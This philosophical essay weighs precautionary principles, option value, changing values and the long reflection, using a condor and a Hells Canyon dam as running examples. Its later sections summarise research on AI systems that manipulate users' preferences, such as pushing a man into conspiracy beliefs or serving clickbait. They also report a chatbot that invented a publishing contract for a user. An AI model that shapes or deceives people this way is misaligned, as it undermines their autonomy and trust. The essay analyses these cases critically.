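- Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later.
- Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

A required ratio of 1 already deals with the first two problems if an official calculates expected values correctly and acts on them. Only the missing probabilities could justify a higher ratio. The principle probably wouldn't protect the condor anyway, because a $10 billion loss would not be a catastrophe for a country as rich as the United States. It might protect an insect that pollinates several major crops.

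### Choosing the best worst case

When officials have no probabilities, they can compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophers call this rule maximin. As a general rule it is absurd, since somebody who always followed it would hardly leave the house. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it as a precautionary principle for a limited range of cases, using conditions he took from John Rawls:

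- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster.

If the 2% figure comes from a good record of similar species, the first condition fails and maximin doesn't apply. If it is a guess, the second condition matters more. A rich country might care little about $300 million of oil, while a poor one might care a great deal. The conditions therefore imply a threshold, the gain at which people start to care, but they don't help anyone find it.

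*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. It also argues that precautionary principles can't be ranked by strength. For example, slowing down in fog and posting an extra lookout are both precautions, but neither is a stronger version of the other.

Even when Gardiner's conditions hold, maximin may not favor preservation. Bishop had defended the safe minimum standard by treating the decision as a game against nature in which society tries to limit its largest possible loss. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, rejected that argument after finding that two equally plausible games give opposite answers.

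The condor example can produce the same conflict. Suppose the condor definitely holds the cure for a disease that would do $10 billion of damage, but the disease has only a 2% chance of ever breaking out. Maximin favors preservation because the worst outcome of drilling, an incurable epidemic, is worse than the worst outcome of preservation, going without the oil.

Now suppose the disease is certain to break out, but there is only a 2% chance that the condor holds a cure. If officials preserve the condor, the worst outcome is an epidemic with no cure and no oil. If they allow drilling, people suffer the epidemic but have the oil. Officials following maximin would now allow drilling, although the expected loss from drilling is still $200 million.

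The same reversal affects less extreme kinds of pessimism. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two possible foundations for worst-case rules. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the probabilities are unfavorable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is the risk avoidance in her own theory. The table gives the required ratio for each, assuming experts put the 2% chance between 1% and 6%, and treating dollars as units of wellbeing.

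| Decision rule | Certain cure, 2% chance of disease | Certain disease, 2% chance of cure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguity aversion (least favorable probability) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Risk avoidance, with r(p) = p² | 2 | 0.02 |
| Maximin | 50 | 0 |
| Smallest possible regret | 25 | 25 |

Pessimistic rules favor whichever option better protects people from the worst outcome. Keeping a bird that probably holds no cure gives them little protection, so these rules don't necessarily favor preservation.

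The last rule in the table gives the same answer in both cases. Regret here is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in hindsight. If the oil is worth G, preservation could cause a regret of G, and drilling could cause a regret of $10 billion − G. The rule therefore allows drilling only if G is at least $5 billion. But this rule also ignores probability. It would set the same threshold if the chance of losing the $10 billion were one in a million, which is far too high for an expected loss of $10,000.

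### Precaution carries risks too

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein calls weak rules such as Principle 15 sensible but objects to strong rules that require precautions against any possible harm. He argues that strong rules forbid every course, including doing nothing, because inaction can also be harmful. For example, microbes that could clean up an oil spill might also spread and do damage. A strong rule forbids officials both to release the microbes and to leave the oil where it is.

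One reply is to limit the rule to irreversible harm. This works in some cases, but it doesn't settle the choice about the condor if power stations would burn more coal without the oil. People could stop burning coal later, but any deaths from the smoke would be irreversible too. Officials would have to compare the possible deaths with the possible extinction, and the rule gives no method for doing that.

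Gardiner's conditions avoid the paralysis because maximin applies only if the cautious option has an acceptable worst outcome. If extra coal smoke might kill thousands of people, neither option meets that condition, so the rule forbids neither but doesn't help officials choose between them.

*The precautionary principle* defends the principle differently, as guidance on how to set out a decision, and leaves the standard rules for making the decision unchanged. It says officials should compare feasible alternatives and include outcomes that scientists are unsure about. This guidance is meant to stop an analyst from leaving out the condor's possible medical value because nobody can prove it. Once she includes it, the expected loss is $200 million, the required ratio is 1, and the drilling goes ahead unless there is a better alternative.

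### Who decides what is unacceptable?

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports a common complaint that current versions of the principle are too vague to guide decisions. The same complaint applies to "unacceptably large", because two officials could agree on every fact about the condor, including the $300 million cost of saving it, and still disagree about whether the safe minimum standard allows drilling.

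One possible reply is that institutions can make such judgments, much as juries decide what counts as reasonable doubt. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt a project if, among other conditions, its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of alternatives that would protect the species. That seems to require a ratio of benefits above 1, although Congress didn't specify a number. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, but Congress exempted the dam anyway in 1979.

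Cost-benefit analysis also depends on judgment, for example about the discount rate or the value of a visit to Hells Canyon. But analysts have to write down their assumptions, so critics can change one and see whether the answer changes. Critics can't do that when an official simply declares a cost unacceptable.

Bishop treats the question of when costs become excessive as one of distribution between generations. That is a better question than whether the cost sounds large, but the people answering it would also have to pay, which gives them a reason to find the cost unacceptable.

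### The reversal test

Another objection is that precautionary rules may just protect whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

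Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for things as they are status quo bias, and they designed the reversal test to detect it. Their main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent, but the same steps apply to a country's wild rivers:

1. Pick a quantity that the proposal would change. A new dam might reduce the length of undammed river by 50 miles.
2. Ask someone who opposes the change about a change in the opposite direction, such as removing old dams to free 50 miles of river.
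3. If she opposes that too, ask why the present length is better than either a little more or a little less.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reversal test works because a quantity can take many values, and few of them are likely to be better than all the values nearby. It would be a remarkable coincidence if past governments had dammed exactly the right length of river. Under the test, anyone who rejects change in both directions has to justify keeping things as they are, whereas the Wingspread statement requires people who want a change to justify it.

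Most people who want to save the condor easily pass the reversal test, because they would like the population to grow beyond 50 birds. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the test is less decisive for large changes, which would include extinction.

Bostrom and Ord accept that someone can have good reasons to oppose change in both directions. One is the cost of making the change, which may be why the United States has never fully adopted the metric system. Removing a dam might cost more than the restored river would be worth.

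### Is irreversibility a good reason to fail the test?

Irreversibility can justify opposing a new dam, but it doesn't usually justify opposing the removal of an old one, because people who regret removing a dam can build it again. Someone who opposes both therefore usually needs another reason to oppose the removal. By contrast, releasing a new organism into the wild and wiping out an existing one may both be permanent, so irreversibility can be a reason to oppose both.

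Bostrom and Ord also argue that uncertainty about a change favors the status quo only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. That is true if the choice is between acting now and never acting, but it can be false if people can learn more before deciding. In the original canyon example, building the dam at once was better than preserving the canyon permanently, but waiting to learn more was better than either.

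This justifies keeping the canyon wild only as long as waiting remains useful. A planner who gives this reason should be able to say what she hopes to learn, when she expects to learn it, and what result would persuade her to build. If she would oppose the dam whatever she learned, she needs another reason, such as that the canyon has no substitute.

Bostrom and Ord also propose the Double Reversal Test. They imagine a poison in the water supply that lowers people's intelligence, and a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Most people would approve of the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

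The same reasoning fails for a canyon. Suppose an earthquake destroys an old dam, and the government floods a wild canyon to replace the lost power. Years later, engineers rebuild the old dam. People may now want to keep both dams, but only because removing the newer one would not bring back the canyon. Their choice doesn't show that flooding the canyon would have been a good idea without the earthquake.

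## What if the choice changes the values by which it will be judged?

If people come to prefer the landscape they grow up beside, whether a reservoir or a wild canyon, their values are endogenous, meaning that the choice itself shapes them. When a planner asks which outcome later people will approve of, the answer then depends on which one she picks.

Suppose A is a reservoir and B is the wild canyon, and three groups rate both out of 10.

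| Who is rating | A: reservoir | B: wild canyon |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 5 | 6 |
| People who grow up with the reservoir | 10 | 4 |
| People who grow up with the wild canyon | 3 | 9 |

If the planner builds the dam, the people who live with it will be delighted and will think losing the canyon mattered little. If she doesn't, the people who live with the canyon will be nearly as pleased and will hate the idea of a dam. A poll taken in 2150 would support whichever decision she made, so it can't help her choose.

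The planner can break the tie by choosing the 10 over the 9 only if a 10 from one group means more satisfaction than a 9 from the other, and the groups may use the scale differently. Adding 2 to both of the canyon people's ratings, for example, would make them 5 and 11. They would still prefer the canyon by the same amount, but they would now have the higher score. If the planner wants to add up how strongly each group feels, she also has to assume that a one-point difference means the same difference in satisfaction for everybody.

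A required ratio needs even more, because ratios depend on where zero is. In the table, people who grow up with the reservoir rate it 2.5 times as high as the canyon. If every rating were 10 points higher, the ratio would be 20 to 14, or about 1.4. Someone who requires a ratio of at least 2 would build the dam on the first set of numbers and reject it on the second, though nobody's preferences have changed.

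### How people come to like what they have

In 1972, officials in Los Angeles put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard. The following year, the planner Martin Krieger argued in a *Science* article called "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" that there was probably very little wrong with them. He reasoned that people learn to want rare environments, so a government could teach them to want ones that are cheaper to supply.

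Suppose that keeping a grove of real trees costs 10 and gives people 12 of enjoyment. Plastic trees cost 2, and a campaign that teaches people to enjoy them just as much costs 1. The plastic trees yield a net gain of 9, compared with 2 for the real ones. An analyst who accepts whatever tastes people end up with has no obvious objection, because by her figures nobody loses anything. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1974 that this way of thinking treats people's wants as given, even though the choice helps determine them.

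The values by which a choice is judged can change without anyone planning it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noted that each generation of his colleagues measured the decline of fish stocks from the level at the start of their careers. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest group named five times as many depleted species as the youngest did, and few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there.

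Shifting baselines come partly from ignorance, which a good history book could correct. But they also make large losses easier to accept when they happen gradually. If each generation accepts losing a tenth of the wild river it grew up with, only about 35% is left after ten generations. The first generation might have been horrified by a proposal to dam two-thirds of it at once.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined a more troubling mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, usually without noticing. He objected to judging a society by how satisfied people are if they are satisfied only because they have given up on the alternatives.

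Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. If someone prefers the country while living there, the city after moving there, and the country again after moving back, she is adapting to her surroundings. If she has tried both and still prefers the city wherever she lives, she has probably learned something about herself.

A dam makes this test much harder to run. People who grow up with the reservoir can visit other canyons but can't try living beside the one that was drowned, while people who grow up with the wild canyon can still build the dam. Their approval of the canyon is therefore somewhat better evidence, because they could change it. It's hardly conclusive, though, since the California electricity customers whom Bostrom and Ord discuss had a real alternative, and most still preferred whatever service they were used to.

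### When one person makes the choice

Philosophers have mostly studied how choices change values in individual lives. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* describes a kind of personal decision with four features. The decision changes the person's core beliefs and desires, she can't reverse it, she knows both of these things when she decides, and the option she rejected stays with her as a standard for judging how her life went. The essay's examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry.

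On the usual account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires the person's rationality base. An ordinary decision leaves the base mostly unchanged. According to *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021), a big decision is difficult because the person has to weigh the options with her current outlook, which the decision will change.

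Ullmann-Margalit thinks the choice can change how a person assigns value as well as the ratings themselves, so that she can't work out her future ratings from her present ones. The two-outcome example avoids this difficulty because the planner has all six ratings in advance.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), her later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy and approved of the person he had become. She asks who is entitled to judge whether he chose correctly. His earlier self disliked the prospect of becoming someone who liked boring evenings, as well as the evenings themselves.

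The philosopher L. A. Paul made such problems widely known in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that she means experiences that both teach people something they couldn't learn without having them and change what they care about. Her best-known thought experiment concerns someone who can become a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed the values by which they judge it.

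Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as claiming only that a childless person can't rationally decide to have a child by imagining what it would be like, putting a value on that, and working out her preferences from there. Paul doesn't rule out making the decision rationally in some other way. Rushton adds that someone who avoids every transforming choice will also be a different person by middle age. Similarly, leaving the canyon wild shapes the people who grow up there just as surely as flooding it would.

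Ullmann-Margalit explicitly excludes decisions that officials make mainly for others, so applying her analysis to a dam goes beyond what she claimed. A dam is also worse because, after a century, nobody remembers life before the reservoir, whereas the man with the child remembers who he used to be and can compare. People may no longer think about the rejected option at all.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests splitting a big decision into smaller steps that can be undone, such as living together before marrying, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a post there. A planner could likewise build a small, removable diversion before committing to a dam. But she also describes people who drift into a career or a marriage through a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a large one. If each step changes what people want, they may never use their chance to turn back. Someone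 who wants small steps to protect the canyon therefore ought to write down before the first step what result would be a reason to stop.

### Which values should decide?

The table shows how six possible standards apply to the example.

| Standard | Ratings of A and B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 5 and 6 | Canyon |
| Values of the people who result | 10 and 9 | Reservoir |
| Equal mix of present and resulting people | 7.5 and 7.5 | Tie |
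| What every standpoint accepts | All three pairs | Whichever is the default |
| What people would endorse after informed reflection | Unknown | Depends on what they would conclude |
| Values that people acquired by a legitimate process | Some of the three pairs | Canyon, if the reservoir people's values don't count |

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express several of these standards mathematically, because an AI system that serves people's preferences can also change them. They extend a standard model of step-by-step decisions by letting the values of the person who rates the results change from step to step. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by every set of values the person could come to have. The canyon example is ambiguous in this sense. They compared eight standards in small invented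 examples and found that each could either favor influence people may not want or leave the system with almost nothing it was allowed to do. They assumed full knowledge of everyone's values and how those values would change, so better forecasting wouldn't remove the problem.

**Present values** favor the canyon by 6 to 5, and they have the practical advantage that the planner can ask people about them. But a generation can be wrong, and even Krutilla changed his mind about whether to count wilderness. Carroll and colleagues illustrate what they call reward lock-in with a therapy chatbot that learns a man's values at the outset and goes on serving them. If he starts out approving of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them even when he might have come to question them.

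Judging a choice by present values doesn't even guarantee that anyone will stay happy with the result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. An AI assistant acting on his original values should coax him into poetry and keep him at it, even though he would rate every later day at −10.

**The values of the people who result.** If each generation rates only what it gets, the reservoir scores 10 and the canyon 9. This standard respects the people who live with the outcome, and it is close to what economists do when they count later people's willingness to pay. Its weakness is that a planner can score well by producing people who are easy to please.

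Carroll and colleagues describe an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will convert him if it plans over three or more steps. They also prove that if an irreversible change would leave people better satisfied in the long run than they could ever be without it, such a system will make the change when its planning horizon is long enough, however much those people object at first.

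Requiring gains to be some multiple of losses gives little protection here. At Hells Canyon, people alive today would lose 1 from the dam, since they rate it at 5 and the canyon at 6. Each later generation would gain 1, the difference between 10 with the dam and 9 with the canyon. Without discounting, ten later generations are enough to satisfy a ratio of 10. If the ratings measure wellbeing, they should be discounted only for pure time preference. At 0.5% a year, with 30 years to a generation, the later gains still add up to about 6 times today's loss.

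A planner who ignored the distant future would reject the dam in this case, but Carroll and colleagues warn against relying on short horizons. Their counterexample is clickbait. A planner who looks only at the next step will always choose it because it pleases people immediately, even though it destroys their trust later.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice that would change her values should give some weight to her past, present and future selves. She rates each possible life by taking a weighted average of how the selves who would live it value it. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting the weights.

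To apply this to generations, let w be the weight on people alive today and 1 − w the weight on the later people who result from the choice. The reservoir is worth 5w + 10(1 − w) and the canyon 6w + 9(1 − w). The reservoir is better if w is below one half, and the canyon is better if w is above it. Later people will greatly outnumber people alive today, so weighting by numbers favors the reservoir. If the two groups get equal weight, both options are worth 7.5.

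Another way to mix the ratings is to consult both possible groups of later people about both outcomes. Their average is then (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 for the reservoir and (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 for the canyon, so the slight preference of people alive today decides in favor of the canyon at any positive w. The verdict therefore depends on whether people who will never exist should have a say. If the dam goes ahead, nobody will grow up beside the wild canyon to complain about the dam, and it's far from clear that a merely possible complaint should count as much as a real person's enjoyment. The mix also depends on comparing ratings across groups, so a planner could defend almost any decision by adjusting the weights or the scales.

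No such comparison is needed if a change has to be acceptable to everybody. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values that people could come to have. Of the plans that pass, one should then pick a plan that can't be made better by some of these values without becoming worse by others.

The rule forbids flooding the wild canyon, because people alive today and people who would grow up with the canyon both rate flooding it lower than leaving it alone. But if the reservoir already exists, the rule also forbids draining it, because the people who grew up with it would object. The rule therefore protects whatever is already there, which is the bias the reversal test is meant to expose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may permit only inaction.

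It can still approve a compromise. Suppose engineers propose diverting a little water through a small power station and leaving the rest of the canyon wild. If people alive today rate this at 7, reservoir people at 6 and canyon people at 9.5, all three groups prefer the compromise to the untouched canyon. The planner would also have to ask how people who grew up with the power station would rate it, since each new option can produce people with different values.

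**What people would endorse after informed reflection.** Perhaps raw ratings matter less than the ratings people would give if they knew the facts and had thought hard about them. Suppose that after a month on a wild river, people from the reservoir would rate the reservoir 7 and the canyon 8, while nobody else would change sides. Everyone would then prefer the canyon, and the original rating of 10 that people from the reservoir gave it would have been a poor guide to what they cared about.

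This is the most attractive standard when people agree after reflecting, because it explains why some later approval deserves deference and some doesn't. It's much less useful when they disagree. People reflect with habits and concerns that come partly from growing up with one outcome or the other. Paul's argument also implies a limit to how much information can help, since a month on a river can't show someone what it is like to grow up beside one, and nobody can grow up with both outcomes. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing one set of values as the right one is already a moral judgment, and that serving those values may still turn people away from them, as happened to the poet.

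**Values acquired by a legitimate process.** People usually think that education can improve someone's values and that brainwashing can't, even if both leave the person content. If the reservoir people love their lake only because they've given up on anything better, Elster's argument is a reason to disregard their ratings. That leaves two groups, both of which prefer the canyon. But if the reservoir people love the lake because they sail on it every summer, nothing is obviously wrong with how they came to love it.

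The ratings alone can't settle this, because Carroll and colleagues could retell the story about Bob, with the same numbers, so that the influence seemed welcome. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives two real-life cases. In one, a chatbot told a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry that it had negotiated a publishing contract for him with a 100,000 yuan advance, and named a place to meet the agent. The chatbot had invented all of this. In the other, which is more common, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs she hopes to get.

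Ji argues that AI systems can make people feel they are making a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to form and revise their own aims. The guard's case is easy to condemn because it involves deception. The student's case is harder to condemn, since every society steers young people toward some futures and away from others. Children who learn to sail on a reservoir are in much the same position as the student, because somebody else decided, without lying to them, what they would have the chance to love.

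A legitimate process is still worth insisting on because it rules out the easiest way to win approval, working directly on people's minds, but it gives no basis for choosing between two ordinary childhoods.

### Which grounds for caution are left?

Quasi-option value depends on learning something that helps the planner decide. Suppose again that later people will either rate the reservoir 10 and the canyon 4, as the reservoir people do, or rate the reservoir 3 and the canyon 9, as the canyon people do. The planner can build now, preserve the canyon for good, or preserve it for one generation and let the next one choose. The table shows the average rating later people give the outcome of each option, leaving out the first generation and assuming the two groups' ratings are comparable.

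| Chance that later people prefer what they grow up with | Build now | Preserve for good | Wait, then choose | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

At 50%, people's tastes don't depend on what the planner did, and waiting is well worth it. At 100%, her choice determines the next generation's tastes, so she already knows what they will say, and waiting amounts to choosing the canyon. In between, learning has some value, but only to the extent that people's tastes don't follow their surroundings. Above 87.5%, building now gives a higher average than waiting.

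This affects only what the planner hopes to learn from later people's preferences. She may still find out that the salmon can't survive the dam, or that solar power has made it pointless. Such facts can change her decision if she judges by a fixed standard, whether her own values or some better account of what makes a life go well, and the ordinary calculation of quasi-option value then applies. Without a fixed standard, she can't tell whether a discovery is good or bad news.

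Changing values also affect the worry that some losses are beyond compensation. People who grow up with the reservoir rate the canyon at 4, so they won't think anyone owes them anything for it, and they would see a fund set up for them as a bonus rather than compensation. Their great-grandparents, who might have called the loss irreparable, will be dead. Someone who wants a margin because the canyon is distinctive must therefore either count the values of people alive today or hold that the canyon matters whether or not anyone later misses it. Both positions are defensible, but the satisfaction of later people can't support either of them.

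Objections about consent may become stronger when a choice changes the values by which it will be judged. If a surgeon operates without asking and also gives the patient a drug that makes her grateful, her gratitude makes the operation more sinister rather than excusing it, because she has lost both the chance to object beforehand and the ability to object afterward. A planner who floods a canyon, confident that later people will come to like the reservoir, isn't doing anything that bad. But if she treats their approval as a justification, she is relying on something her own decision produced.

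This objection can't rule out all shaping of later people's values, because every option shapes them, including leaving the canyon alone, and so does every parent. It is strongest when somebody changes people's values to get their approval, or when the choice removes what they would need to change their minds. The dam does the second to some extent, whatever the planner intends, because people who grow up with the reservoir and come to love wild rivers will have to find one elsewhere. If the canyon is left wild, people who grow up beside it and find it dull can still flood it.

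## Should options be kept open if future people may use them badly?

Anyone who leaves the canyon wild is trusting later people to decide what happens to it. Those people may know far more than today's planner, but they may also be careless, corrupt or cruel.

Some philosophers would keep options open for civilization as a whole. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, credits William MacAskill and Toby Ord with popularizing the idea of a long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then put off irreversible steps, such as settling other stars, until it had thought through what it should aim at. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, suggests that this might take tens of thousands of years (quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the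 economist Robin Hanson cites other estimates, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

Such delays make sense only if every future year counts equally, and Bostrom's estimate of the loss from settling space late depends on the same assumption. On that assumption, 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the rest of a billion-year future by just over 0.001%.

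MacAskill mainly fears lock-in, where institutions, values or technologies become very hard to change for a very long time. If a world power had locked in its values in 1700, slavery might still be legal.

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) make a more modest case in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, written as advice to the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. They consider a decision less reversible the harder the reversal itself would be. Dyeing a white cloth black, for example, is much easier than making it white again. Similarly, a movement can ally itself with a political party at any time but may never recover its neutrality.

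They also point out that a movement that can take an irreversible step at any time will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the chance that it does so keeps shrinking. The same arithmetic applies to a long reflection. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody ends it by taking an irreversible step, the reflection has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

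### An option is worth what its holder makes of it

Suppose settling a matter now would be worth 60, while leaving it open would be worth 100 if later people use the option well and 0 if they misuse it. If q is the chance of good use, leaving it open is worth 100q on average, which is more than 60 only if q is above 60%. If misuse would be worth −50 instead of 0, q has to be above about 73%.

The 60 may itself be an average, if the present generation has a 60% chance of settling the matter correctly, which is worth 100, and a 40% chance of getting it wrong, which is worth 0. In that case, it should leave the matter open only if later people are more likely to get it right. Expecting future people to judge badly therefore doesn't justify deciding for them unless we also expect them to judge worse than the present generation, which has made mistakes too.

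At Hells Canyon, misusing the option may do only limited harm. In the original two-period example, building the dam at once is worth 100. If the planner waits and a later government builds the dam regardless of what it has learned, people get 30 + 50 = 80. They lose 20 because the dam comes a period late, but they end up with the same dam. Other options are more dangerous because later people can use them to cause something far worse than closing the option would have.

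### The worst futures are the hardest to stop

Human survival may be an option that future people will use badly. Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good could still want to prevent extinction, because extinction is irreversible, while a surviving humanity can learn more and stop later if it finds that it is doing harm, for example by deciding not to settle space.

If extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a bad one worth −200, then the expected value of survival is 70 − 60 = 10. If people could stop half of the bad futures, making those worth 0 instead, the expected value would rise to 70 − 30 = 40. If they could stop only 5% of them, it would rise to 70 − 57 = 13.

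Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give a reason to expect a figure closer to 5%. They argue, in passages quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about space than people would today. Agents good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly decently anyway.

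Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the same post, reaches the same conclusion for people who care most about preventing suffering. He argues that if thoughtful altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He worries about accidents in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before they have finished reflecting, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard for them to agree on stopping anything.

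Using the average chance that people could stop a future, good or bad, can badly overstate the value of survival. Suppose people could stop 98% of good futures and 5% of bad ones if they wanted to, which comes to about 70% of all futures. An analyst who applied that 70% to the bad futures would value survival at 52, when its real value is 13. The power to stop a good future adds nothing to that value, because nobody there will want to use it.

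| Share of bad futures that people can stop | Survival is worth, if a bad future is worth −200 | Survival is worth, if a bad future is worth −300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −20 |
| 5% | 13 | −15.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 25 |

The option affects whether survival is better than extinction only in the last column, where people would have to be able to stop at least 22% of bad futures for survival to be better. In the middle column, survival is better even if they can't stop any. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject only one of the arguments for reducing the risk of extinction, and they conclude that reducing it has positive expected value.

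Gloor doesn't dismiss option value either. He thinks it raises the importance of preventing extinction quite a bit, though not overwhelmingly:

- Some risk of great suffering would remain even after a long reflection, and people could then reduce it.
- Later people may discover something that changes which risks look worst.
- If many people decide after careful thought that the future's joys outweigh its suffering, that may be a sign that the future is better than it now appears.

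One commenter rightly complained that the post's title was too broad, because the objection applies to the case for preventing extinction and not to every case for keeping options open. The objection depends on two features of survival: the worst later outcomes are much worse than closing the option, and the people living in them can't correct course. Neither is true of the canyon. If later people dam it foolishly, they lose a canyon but can still run the rest of their affairs.

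Taken seriously, the objection is a reason to work on the quality of the future as well as its length. Suppose survival is worth 13, as in the 5% case. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds 0.13. Given survival, moving one percentage point of probability from bad futures to good ones adds 0.01 × (100 + 190) = 2.9, about 22 times as much. The comparison depends heavily on the 30%. If bad futures had only a 1% chance, the second improvement would be worth about three times the first. (Pettigrew's cautious donor, who preferred a painless end to humanity, would give the bad futures more weight still.)

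### Moral progress or value drift?

The case for waiting depends on later people judging better, but values can change without improving. Value drift is change in values that does not come from better reasons or information. In passages quoted in Hanson's 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through persuasion that relies on them. A culture can spread because its members have more children or its economy grows faster, but this does not show that its values are better.

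One way to tell whether people have learned something or their values have drifted is to look at why their views changed. Suppose support for wild rivers falls from 60% to 40%. People have learned something if it fell because biologists found that fish do well in reservoirs. But if the cause was that people who love rivers had fewer children, or that a power company ran a clever campaign, values have drifted. Another test is to explain to people how they came by their view and see whether they keep it.

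In practice the causes are mixed, since conquest can spread a true belief and people can come to believe something false because nobody has yet answered the argument for it. Anyone sorting the causes also needs a prior view about which ways of changing a mind are good. The same difficulty arose over whether the reservoir people had acquired their values legitimately.

A simple model shows what reflection has to achieve. Take a moral question with a right answer, and suppose people today have a 60% chance of being right. In each later generation, a society that is wrong has a chance a of correcting its error, and a society that is right has a chance d of losing the truth. In the long run, the two flows balance, and the chance of being right settles at

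a/(a + d)

Suppose the present generation has a 60% chance of settling the matter correctly. If later societies have a 20% chance of correcting an error in each period and a 10% chance of losing a truth, their long-run chance of being right is 67%, so waiting helps a little. If the two rates are equal, that chance is 50%, and the present generation would have done better to settle the matter. Waiting is better only if societies correct errors at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they lose truths.

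In the model, making reflection very long also adds little. With a at 20% and d at 10%, ten generations are enough to reach 66.5%, and another million years would add less than a fifth of a percentage point. To do better, people have to become better at reasoning, rather than just reason for longer. Relatedly, *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists ways in which humans are too flawed to handle very powerful technology, such as being bad at philosophy without realizing it, and warns that fixing these flaws would take a long time and might fail.

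Reflection also starts from the values people already have. A commenter on the option value post imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips but first pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue, which would not reassure anyone else. The commenter thinks option value is most convincing when the person keeping the option open will also use it, which is the case Kreps studied.

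### Can anyone put the world on hold?

Hanson makes a more practical objection in the passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, where he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. The world came to be built around cars without any single vote, for example, and no country could now easily do without them. He says that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and could fairly be called world government.

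The figure of 1 in 95,000 supports him. That is the yearly risk for the whole world, so if 100 groups could each take the irreversible step alone, each group's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 9.5 million. To guarantee that, a government would have to watch everybody closely.

Hanson also thinks a long pause would change people's values. Generations who had known only a static world of philosophical discussion might come to think it ideal, just as people who grow up beside a reservoir approve of it. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

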